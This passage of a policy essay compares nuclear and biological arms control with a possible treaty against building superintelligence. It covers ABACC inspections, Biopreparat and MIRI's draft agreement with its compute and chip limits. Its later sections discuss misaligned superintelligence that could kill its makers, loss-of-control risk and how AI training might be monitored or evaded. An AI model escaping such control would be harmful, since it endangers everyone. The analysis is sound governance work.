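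The five nuclear-weapon states disagreed about almost everything else but cooperated to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The first draft had called for a successor to New START and had said that extending the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely, but both points were cut. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) therefore blames the five as well as the Iran war.

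The conference's failure has had limited immediate effect. Every obligation in the treaty remains in force, inspections continue, and no country left. Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", and an American delegate suggested that review conferences might no longer be relevant. The parties will hold the next one in 2031. The NPT has survived failed conferences before, and it depends much more on what governments think they would gain from a bomb than on whether a conference succeeds.

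That may be changing. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, Russia and China is eroding the cooperation the regime depended on. American allies have also become less sure that the United States would protect them. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and do more to protect other European states. This may help non-proliferation if it reassures them, but a larger arsenal is hard to reconcile with France's commitment under the treaty to pursue disarmament.

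### Prevented or only delayed

Iraq's programme ended because Iraq lost a war and inspectors then destroyed what was left. Libya bought centrifuges and a bomb design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, then gave up its whole programme in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their programmes under American pressure and have gone without the bomb for decades. It is reasonable to say that these states were prevented from getting the bomb, though the treaty was seldom the only cause.

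Diplomacy delayed North Korea's bomb. The 1994 agreement kept the country's plutonium plants shut for eight years, and North Korea first tested a bomb almost 21 years after joining the treaty. The delay had some value, because North Korea would otherwise have built a larger arsenal earlier, but nobody used the time to remove its reasons for wanting one. Iran's case is unresolved. The 2015 agreement held its programme back for about four years, and it is too early to know what the bombing achieved.

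Much of what counts as prevention is also reversible. Robichaud estimates that two dozen countries keep some ability to build a bomb as a hedge. Japan has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, about a thousand significant quantities, all under safeguards. Inspectors would probably notice quickly if Japan began to divert it, but Japan has no bomb mainly because successive governments have decided not to build one.

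## An inspected pledge and an uninspected one: Argentina with Brazil, and the ban on biological weapons

Argentina and Brazil stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1990s, and during the 1980s each announced that it had secretly learned to enrich uranium. Yet in 1991 they promised each other not to build nuclear weapons and started inspecting each other's plants. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons without inspectors in 1972 and broke it on a huge scale. Inspection may explain the difference, but so may the governments' intentions, since the Soviet government wanted the weapons when it signed and the South American governments probably did not.

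### Two secret enrichment programmes

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil both had military governments, and each country's army had plans for a war with the other country. They were also arguing over Itaipu, a dam that Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River just upstream of Argentina. But they agreed that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was unfair, and both resented American attempts to restrict nuclear technology. Under President Carter, the United States held back enriched uranium for a reactor that Argentina was building in Peru, and persuaded West Germany not to sell Brazil enrichment technology.

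Both countries responded by developing their own nuclear technology. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) uses declassified cables and a three-day group interview with former officials to reconstruct what followed. Argentina built a plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, that pumped uranium gas through porous barriers to enrich it. In Brazil, the army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories, which they paid for largely by trading uranium to Iraq for oil. The navy, which wanted reactors for submarines and argued against a bomb, won the contest for money and control.

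In November 1983, Argentina announced that it had succeeded in enriching uranium, after warning Brazil's president by letter. A Brazilian newspaper reported on its front page that Argentina could now build a nuclear weapon. But a Brazilian diplomat in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that the plant had too little power to enrich uranium on a significant scale. This monitoring was cheap and effective, but Brazil could do it only because Argentina had revealed where the plant was.

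Brazil's secrets came out less smoothly. In August 1986 the same newspaper reported that the air force had drilled two deep shafts for nuclear tests at Cachimbo, in northern Brazil. The Brazilian government told Argentina that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Argentina, which had no right to inspect the site, decided not to press the matter.

### The presidents' visits

The generals had begun the cooperation themselves, settling the Itaipu dispute in 1979 and signing a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. An American congressman, Paul Findley, had suggested in 1977 that the two countries inspect each other. Brazil dismissed the idea at once, but Argentina kept returning to it.

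Argentina's first civilian president after the dictatorship, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed mutual safeguards in March 1985. José Sarney, who became Brazil's president that year, agreed only to a working group. Only a month before the two met that November, Brazilian military aircraft had twice changed course to fly over Pilcaniyeu. At the meeting, Alfonsín asked to visit the Itaipu dam immediately, to show that the old quarrel was over.

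In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to see Pilcaniyeu. In April 1988 Sarney showed Alfonsín the Brazilian enrichment plant at Iperó, and in November Sarney visited Argentina's reprocessing plant at Ezeiza. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission had advised against letting Alfonsín into Iperó because he feared, correctly, that one visit would lead to demands for more openness.

A president on a tour cannot tell what a plant is enriching uranium for, so the visits verified very little. They were useful mainly because they ended the secrecy around the plants and showed both countries' armed forces that civilians were taking charge. It also helped that Brazil had announced its own enrichment capability in 1987. Sarney's adviser Rubens Ricupero recalled that this made it easier to freeze the situation, because "with the game tied, no one was ahead of anyone". In 1946, by contrast, the United States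 was ahead of the Soviet Union.

### How the two countries check each other

In November 1990 Argentina and Brazil agreed on a common system to account for nuclear material and on reciprocal inspections, according to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International. They exchanged lists of their plants and material in January 1991 and began visiting each other's sites without waiting for a treaty, as a participant recalled in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*. The treaty that followed in July allows only peaceful uses of nuclear energy and bans all nuclear explosions, including the "peaceful" ones that both countries had wanted to keep as an option.

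The treaty also created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, or ABACC, in Rio de Janeiro. Dunlap notes in *ABACC to the future* that it is still the only agency of its kind that two countries run together. It borrows its inspectors from the two governments and sends Brazilians to Argentine plants and Argentines to Brazilian ones. According to the news agency IPS, Brazilians made 58 visits in 2009 and Argentines made 60.

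*30 years of ABACC* (Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, 2021) describes how an inspection works. The inspectors first go to headquarters, where the staff brief them and give them seals and instruments. At the plant they use much the same methods as the IAEA. The permanent staff then review the inspectors' written conclusions. If a discrepancy remains unexplained, it goes to a commission that represents both governments, and a country that has broken the agreement must correct the breach.

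The American consultants of 1946 worried that able people would not want to work as inspectors. Borrowing inspectors partly addresses this, because an Argentine who works in the nuclear sector at home knows what a Brazilian plant should look like and has a personal reason to care whether Brazil is building a bomb.

ABACC is also fairly small. In 2025 it had 98 inspectors and carried out 119 inspections at 75 sites. It had 45 cameras to monitor sites between inspections.

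Two countries that inspected only each other could cheat together, so their neighbours would have had little reason to trust the results. In December 1991, Argentina and Brazil therefore signed a second agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, and it came into force in 1994. The IAEA makes its own measurements and has to reach its own conclusions. To avoid doing everything twice, the two agencies share equipment and carry out many inspections together, including unannounced ones at enrichment plants. Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Three Decades of ABACC*, count more than 3,500 ABACC inspections since the agency began.

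The system has gaps. Brazil opened an industrial enrichment plant at Resende in 2004 but would not let inspectors see the centrifuges, saying it feared industrial espionage. Inspectors can still measure the uranium that goes in and comes out. The system is weaker at finding undeclared plants, which were also the problem in Iraq. As of 2015, both countries still refused the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more power to look for such plants, according to *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015).

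### How much inspection contributed

Inspection started more than a decade after Argentina and Brazil began cooperating, so it cannot explain why they did. There may not have been a nuclear race to stop, either. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) concluded that the countries' political rivalry never became a nuclear one. Spektor likewise finds no sign that either government expected the other to build a bomb soon.

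This conclusion is open to doubt. Much of the evidence comes from retired officials, and Mallea and colleagues warn that they tended to remember events as smoother than the documents show. Both countries also use the story of their success to keep more intrusive inspectors away. A few Brazilian officers did want a bomb, and some Argentine officers discussed the value of nuclear weapons after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. The Cachimbo shafts are hard to explain if nobody in Brazil was thinking about a test. Spektor summarises other scholars who believe that each country wanted the technology as insurance against the other.

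The generals had already signed the 1980 agreement, but the civilian governments took the cooperation much further. Alfonsín and Sarney both wanted to weaken their armed forces' hold on nuclear policy. They also had an economic reason to cooperate, because both countries were deep in crisis and their finance ministries thought that suspicious nuclear programmes were driving away foreign investors.

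Inspection probably became more valuable later, when Brazilian politics changed. Under President Lula, who took office in 2003, a science minister said that Brazil should learn how to build a bomb, and lost his job over it. The vice-president later praised nuclear weapons as a deterrent. American diplomats reported in 2009 that if Brazil left ABACC or moved towards a bomb, Argentina would respond with an advanced peaceful project, such as a nuclear-powered icebreaker. Argentina's own inspectors regularly visited Brazilian plants, which probably made it easier to stay this calm.

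### Why the biological ban had no inspectors

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war, but countries could still make them, and several reserved the right to use them in retaliation. In 1968 Britain proposed banning the weapons altogether and leaving chemical weapons for a separate treaty. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969. In March 1971 the Soviet Union, which had insisted on dealing with both kinds of weapon together, suddenly submitted its own draft of a ban on biological weapons alone. According to UNODA, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical texts that August, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

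Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, told him in 1971 that neither the British nor the Soviet draft provided for on-site verification, though people often blame the Soviets for the lack of inspectors. Kissinger wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* that effective inspections would have been "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR". American officials also doubted the weapons' military use, so they were content with a procedure for complaints to the United Nations. Because the United States had already given up its own programme, any promise from others seemed like a gain that required no further concession.

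This reasoning had two weaknesses. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. And if the Soviets cheated, the United States could not easily respond in kind, because it had dismantled its programme and did not want to restart it.

The treaty's definition would have made inspection difficult anyway. The treaty forbids biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, as FAS quotes it. The same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector would have to judge what a laboratory's work was for. The consultants of 1946 had tried to spare nuclear inspectors this task.

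### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union already had an old biological weapons programme. At some point between 1969 and 1971, while negotiating the ban, it decided to build a much larger one, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist, warned the leadership that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make weapons. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Several Soviet scientists told Zilinskas and a co-author that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in weapons research, and used it to gain political power and to steer money to scientists he favoured.

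Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that claimed to make medicines. Zilinskas dates the secret order to establish it to 1971, and FAS's *Biological Weapons* dates its founding to 1973. Biopreparat had about 40 research and production sites, and roughly half of its staff did work on cures and antidotes, which made the cover story more convincing. At its peak, the whole Soviet programme had between 25,000 and 32,000 workers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists five military sites in the programme besides the civilian institutes.

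The Soviets classified this programme more strictly than their nuclear weapons, because it was illegal. Even so, there were warning signs. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation but never filed a complaint with the Security Council.

The programme's real size became known only when people who had worked in it left the country. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. According to FAS, his account showed the programme was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. A more senior official, Ken Alibek, followed in 1992. That year President Yeltsin admitted the programme had violated the treaty and ordered it to stop. Russian officials have since gone back to saying it was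 purely defensive.

The lack of inspection also allowed Soviet officials to believe, or claim to believe, that the Americans were cheating. The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the United States was still developing biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Regular inspections in the United States might have made the KGB's story harder to sustain. But Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers knew the American programme had closed and let others keep believing it continued.

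### The protocol that failed in 2001

After Pasechnik's defection, governments tried to add the verification that the treaty lacked. In 1991 the treaty's members asked a group of experts to study possible methods, and in September 1994 a special conference agreed on a mandate for negotiations. Dando and Whitby (2025) followed those negotiations as outside participants.

By 2001 the negotiators had a draft protocol. It would have required states to declare their defensive programmes, high-security laboratories and vaccine plants. An international agency would have visited some of the declared sites at random and investigated suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch a determined cheater but would expose American defensive research and drug companies' secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the negotiations collapsed. Many American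 allies had wanted to continue. The United States was not the only obstacle, however, because other governments were still arguing over export controls and the rules for investigations.

The American argument about cheaters was stronger for a small programme than for a large one. Suppose an agency may visit any of 500 sites in a country, 50 of them do forbidden work, and inspectors have a one-in-five chance of recognising that work when they visit. Ten random visits a year would have an 18 percent chance of exposing the programme in the first year and a 95 percent chance within 15 years. If the country had one secret laboratory instead of 50, the chance within 15 years would be 6 percent.

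A government could improve its chances of avoiding detection by leaving its most incriminating sites off the list or by preparing for visits. But a programme as big as Biopreparat would have been difficult to hide for long from an agency with these powers. The protocol could therefore have deterred another programme of that size while doing little about a small weapons project, and governments disagreed about whether that benefit outweighed the drawbacks.

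### Would inspectors have changed either outcome?

Without ABACC, Argentina and Brazil would probably still have no nuclear weapons, though they would trust each other less and face more foreign pressure. If the Biological Weapons Convention had required inspections, the Soviet Union would probably have refused to sign, because it had already decided to build biological weapons. If it had signed anyway, inspections might have limited it to a much smaller programme.

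Other countries' records also count against a simple rule that inspected pledges hold and uninspected ones fail. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting the country. The United States appears to have kept its promise to give up biological weapons even though nobody was checking.

The weapons differ too much for a fair test of inspection. ABACC can compare how much uranium a plant should have with how much it has. That method would work poorly for living organisms, because a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample. ABACC also covers two neighbours and about 75 sites, while the biological treaty has more than 180 members and applies to any laboratory that could do forbidden work.

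States may also accept inspection because they already intend to comply. Argentina and Brazil could open their plants because they had little to hide, while the Soviet Union could not have opened Biopreparat without ending it or being caught. A state's willingness to accept inspectors is therefore some evidence of its intentions. Refusal is weaker evidence of guilt, because the United States turned down the 2001 protocol three decades after giving up its own biological weapons, and Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors after he had suspended his programmes.

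## Whether AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that matter to a treaty

Many specialists think AI is too unlike a nuclear weapon for nuclear history to be a good guide to an AI treaty. The comparison is still popular. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an equivalent of the IAEA for AI, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested something like the agency that regulates American nuclear power stations (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Others use the comparison to call for a race to build AI instead of controls on it. In 2024 a commission advising Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

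Christopher LaRoche, who teaches international relations, and Ankit Panda criticised comparing AI to nuclear weapons in a 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. In a passage that Gibbons quotes, they wrote that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. In their 2026 podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, they discuss what eight decades of nuclear governance can teach as well as what they cannot. They argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

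In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe thought the 1940s were worth studying for lessons about AI, but they listed eleven ways in which the comparison is poor. Several of these look different now.

| Difference they named in 2021 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Private companies develop AI, whereas states controlled early nuclear technology. | Still true, though governments take much more interest. |
| AI research is international and largely public. | Less true. The leading companies publish little about how they train their best models. |
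| AI has great economic value and low barriers to entry. | The value has grown, but the most capable models have become far more expensive to build. |
| The dangers of AI are harder to grasp. | More people take them seriously, but experts still disagree. |
| AI accidents are harder to prevent, because the systems adapt. | Still true. |
| Nuclear activity is easier to check from outside. | Still true, though researchers have proposed ways to monitor chips. |
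| AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. | Still true. |
| The bomb arrived at the end of a catastrophic war. | Still true. |
| Hiroshima showed everyone the danger. | Nothing comparable has happened with AI. |
| Today's great powers have less opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union had. | Doubtful. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. |
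| Today's great powers know more about each other. | Probably true in general, but much less true of what their AI laboratories can do. |

### Private companies and commercial value

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting in February 2026 at which more than 60 specialists found the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons "informative and incomplete". They stressed that private companies lead American AI research, so the government has little direct influence over it. Truman could have stopped the American bomb programme with an order, but a president who wanted to stop an AI company might need a new law and would probably have to defend it in court.

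Other treaties have overcome this obstacle. Governments sign treaties and then regulate the companies on their territory. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private chemical plants, and the 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs) that private companies made. LaRoche and Panda are right that a government has to control its own laboratories before it can promise anything about them. But companies can always object that domestic limits would hand the lead to a foreign rival, so a government may not be able to finish that work first, and domestic law and an international agreement may have to develop together.

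The money at stake is harder to deal with. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion, while investment in AI data centres exceeds $400 billion. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty he helped draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares AI with CFCs. The CFC market was worth about $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, while the shares of a single chip company, Nvidia, were worth $4 trillion at the time of the talk. He guessed that the AI industry was about 30 times larger, though the value of a company's shares is hard to compare with the size of a market.

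The Non-Proliferation Treaty let states keep nuclear power while giving up nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that nuclear power provides less than 10 percent of the world's energy, so nuclear rules did not affect most of the economy. By contrast, Scher concedes that more powerful AI systems are also more dangerous.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that a ban on superintelligence would leave today's products alone. Companies would then keep most of their current income, but their investors have also paid for the next generation of models. A government might also have to give up the faster medical research or economic growth it expected from those models, whereas a ban on the hydrogen bomb would not have deprived civilians of anything.

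### A danger without a Hiroshima

The same specialists described the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons as certain and fairly well understood, and those of AI as uncertain and changing. Several writers on AI governance go further and say that the response to Hiroshima was unified, whereas people today disagree about AI.

Such unity probably never existed. Hiroshima helped put atomic energy on the United Nations' agenda within months, but by mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. People also didn't need a disaster to propose controls. Bohr, Bush and Conant proposed them before anyone had exploded a bomb, and Fermi and Rabi suggested their pledge when nobody knew whether a hydrogen bomb would work.

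A disaster can also push governments away from a treaty. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by ordering a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. An AI accident that killed many people might frighten governments into a treaty, but an AI attack that won a war would probably make other governments want the same weapon.

Disagreement about the danger still makes an AI treaty harder to reach. In 1946 Truman and Stalin disagreed about how to control the bomb, but neither doubted that it worked. A leader today can believe that superintelligence is impossible, distant or easy to control, and can find a reputable expert who agrees. Such a leader will see little benefit in a treaty and won't give up much to get one.

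### Public knowledge and copied models

The basic physics of fission was public by 1939, and Soviet spies then supplied much of the rest. The Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors. A treaty could therefore still work when the knowledge is public, if builders also need something scarce. For AI, that might be advanced chips.

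Chips may not be scarce enough for a treaty to control, according to AI Frontiers. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China despite American export controls, and Chinese companies may eventually make equivalents. Better algorithms also reduce how much computing power a given model needs.

Even with their expertise, advanced nuclear programmes reportedly still need nearly half as much plutonium per bomb as beginners. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for a certain AI model much further. If they halved it every year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. A treaty that limited only compute would then become steadily easier to evade, unless it also slowed research on algorithms or lowered its limits.

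Once a company has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy, a problem that nuclear negotiators never had. A treaty is therefore unlikely to take back models that people already have. This is a weaker objection to a ban on future systems, because nobody can download a model that hasn't been trained. For the same reason, a treaty would be much harder to enforce if it came after the first dangerous model than if it came before.

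### The missing plateau

A state's first nuclear weapon is very valuable, because even one crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that further weapons add little once a state has a secure "second strike", the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. This drop in value gave the Non-Proliferation Treaty an obvious line to draw between having no bombs and having one. It also let the superpowers tolerate a few hidden missiles when each already had thousands.

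AI seems to have neither a clear threshold nor a plateau. AI Frontiers argues that its value rises gradually with performance, so any line in a treaty will be somewhat arbitrary. If there is also no plateau, a state that crosses the line can keep gaining by going further. Under the rule from Avenhaus's inspection games, if the penalty is 5, deterring a violation that gains 10 requires a 67 percent chance of timely detection. With the same penalty, the required chance rises to 80 percent for a gain of 20 and 89 percent for a gain of 40.

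One reply is that nuclear weapons limit what a country can gain from a lead in AI, because it cannot dictate terms to a rival that can still destroy its cities. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed this question on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could remove the trailing country's protection by letting its rival disarm it without suffering devastating retaliation.

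Nobody knows yet whether deterrence will hold, but the answer affects who would want a treaty. If it holds, the leading state gives up less by stopping. If it fails, the trailing state has the most to fear from an unlimited race, but may still refuse a freeze that keeps it behind, as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

### Dangerous systems that look like useful ones

It may be hard for one country to see how far another has got with AI. The first Soviet atomic test released debris that an American aircraft could collect, but a company could train a model with a dangerous new ability without visibly changing its data centre.

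Enrichment plants pose a milder version of this problem. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed to solve it by letting only an international authority run them. A treaty could similarly ban every training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose. That would solve part of the problem, but it would disrupt civilian work much more than the 1946 proposal would have, because it would stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones. Hardly any civilian industry depended on uranium in 1946.

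### Would a superintelligence destroy its owner?

Scher also names a difference that would make an AI treaty easier to keep than a nuclear one. A bomb gives its owner an advantage over rivals, but a "misaligned" superintelligence, one pursuing goals its makers did not intend, would in his words "kill you too, along with the rest of the world". A government that expected this would have no reason to cheat by secretly building one.

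Whether a government has a reason to cheat on an AI treaty depends on how likely its leaders think they are to lose control of a superintelligence. Suppose they value a superintelligence they control at 10 and one they lose control of at −90. If m is the chance of losing control, building one is worth 10(1 − m) − 90m on average, or 10 − 100m, which is negative when m is above 10 percent. A leader who puts the risk at 20 percent would rather nobody built one, but a leader who puts it at 5 percent expects to gain 5 by cheating. Inspectors would have to deter the second leader, as they would have had to deter Stalin from building nuclear weapons.

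Fear of a rival can lead even leaders who take the danger seriously to race. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 20 percent risk of disaster whoever builds it, and that a leader values disaster at −90, controlling a superintelligence at 10, and living under a rival who controls one at −30. Building first is worth −10 on average. Holding back is worth 0 if the rival also holds back and −42 if the rival builds. Racing is therefore the better choice if the chance that the rival will build exceeds about 24 percent. A leader who was certain that the rival would build would race at any risk short of certain disaster, because a rival's uncontrolled superintelligence would be just as deadly as the leader's own.

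If both governments accepted Scher's premise, they would still need verification, but mainly to reassure each other. With these numbers, each would have to be at least 76 percent sure that the other was complying. This would be more promising than the situation in 1946, when Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans promised.

Governments can easily overestimate a rival, though. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win the race if America slows down misread Chinese capabilities. The title refers to American fears in the late 1950s of a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Leaders who made the same mistake about AI could race even though both sides preferred to stop.

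Scher's argument is also weaker for leaders who accept that a careless laboratory might lose control of an AI but trust their own engineers. During the Second World War, physicists on the American bomb project considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They correctly calculated that it would not, and the work continued. The precedent suggests that if its experts are reassuring, a government will accept a project that could destroy its own country. AI experts disagree about the danger, so a government that wants reassurance can probably find experts who will give it.

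The argument's biggest weakness is that it applies only to the final step to superintelligence. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where nobody can see the edge, and concludes that everyone should brake early. But each advance along the way may give a government better weapons, better spying or a richer economy. A treaty that stopped development well short of superintelligence would forbid many systems that governments could probably control, and a state could still gain by secretly building one.

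### What writers on AI take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history or theory to draw lessons for AI. Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA" alongside "artificial intelligence", screened the results, and then followed up references in the works selected. The works fall into four groups: the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

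Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly. Writers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. For instance, the many critiques of an "IAEA for AI" help show which parts of the nuclear system would not transfer.

This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, though Hatz's selection of works favours it. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so writers who thought the comparison worthless were less likely to be included. A concept can also help someone think about a treaty without showing that the treaty would work.

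### Which lessons carry over

The Baruch Plan's lesson about unequal bargains hardly depends on the technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that a rival will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that the major powers do not yet have a similar understanding of what would make AI competition stable.

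AI, like nuclear weapons, is vulnerable to espionage. Toby Ord, another writer in the review, concludes from the leaks at Los Alamos that even extreme secrecy would not keep rivals far behind. A country planning to race ahead and then use its lead to make AI safe might therefore have very little time to do so. Theft could be even more damaging with AI, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the finished model, whereas Soviet spies got only instructions for building a bomb.

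Panda and his co-author James McKeon think people writing about AI tend to mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian, while arms control treaties let rival states check each other's compliance with agreed limits. An American–Chinese limit on AI would need the second kind from the start, and an agency modelled on the IAEA would not automatically provide it. They also judge that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expect the same with AI.

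The IAEA's accounting methods mostly would not work for AI. Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium because theft reduces the stock, but copying a model leaves the original intact. A ban on superintelligence also could not tolerate small violations as the START treaties did, since one hidden success could defeat the ban's purpose.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's enforcement is also a doubtful model for AI. AI Frontiers describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. The United States and its allies now have some such control over advanced chips, but Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to end it. A ban on superintelligence would also require the strongest states to restrain themselves first, whereas the nuclear treaty let them keep their weapons.

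AI Frontiers recommends working instead through national regulators and international standards bodies, such as the one for civil aviation. That seems sensible for most uses of AI, where companies and governments both want products that work safely. But it would do little to stop a government from secretly trying to build a superintelligence, which AI Frontiers acknowledges might give its creator a lasting advantage.

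## Draft treaties against building superintelligence

The most detailed plan for stopping governments and companies from building a superintelligence is a draft agreement of fifteen articles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, published it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) starts from the argument of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues think even a 10 percent chance of this justifies a halt, possibly for decades. They call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that no government is ready to sign.

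### Two countries in charge

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council. The council would decide by consensus, appoint the head of a Coalition Technical Body and have the power to veto that body's decisions. Other countries could join the agreement, but would have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. The council could amend the agreement without their consent, whereas amending the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the approval of a majority of its parties.

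The authors want nearly every country to join. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China might gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

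In August 2025, Scher described a new international agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would do the monitoring. The November draft leaves much of this work to American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services. That brings it closer to the arms control treaties, in which rivals checked each other.

### Limits on training and chips

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

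| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Over 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Over 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The upper limit on training compute is lower than what companies already use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the limit to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. People could keep using those models. The draft treaty sets the limit low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better algorithms will produce more capable models with the same compute.

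The middle band would affect many more people. A French or Indian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector, though the technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars. Any unauthorised run that broke the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed treating an unauthorised uranium mine in much the same way.

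To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into registered, monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only this one would gather chips together in this way. Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a system to fail first at controlling hidden chips.

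Countries that stayed out would generally be unable to buy AI chips from members. They would also need the technical body's approval to buy most other modern chips, because the draft covers every chip made with the 28-nanometre process or a more advanced one. These restrictions would give countries a strong reason to join, but they would also punish countries with no interest in superintelligence.

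Most of the clauses have a precedent, which the authors identify article by article.

| Subject | Earlier model | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | NPT: nuclear-weapon states may not help others get the bomb | Members must help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop outsiders |
| Size limits | The 1974 limit of 150 kilotons on underground nuclear tests | Limits apply to companies and universities as well as governments |
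| Registers | START: lists of weapons and their locations | Lists of privately owned chips, updated every 90 days |
| Factories | INF Treaty: inspectors at the factory gate | Inspectors follow each AI chip from manufacture to installation |
| Research | The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | An international ban in place of a national secrecy law |
| Informants | No protection in the NPT | Protection from retaliation, and asylum for informants and their families |
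| Leaving | NPT: three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the country must give up or disable its large chip clusters |

### Banning research

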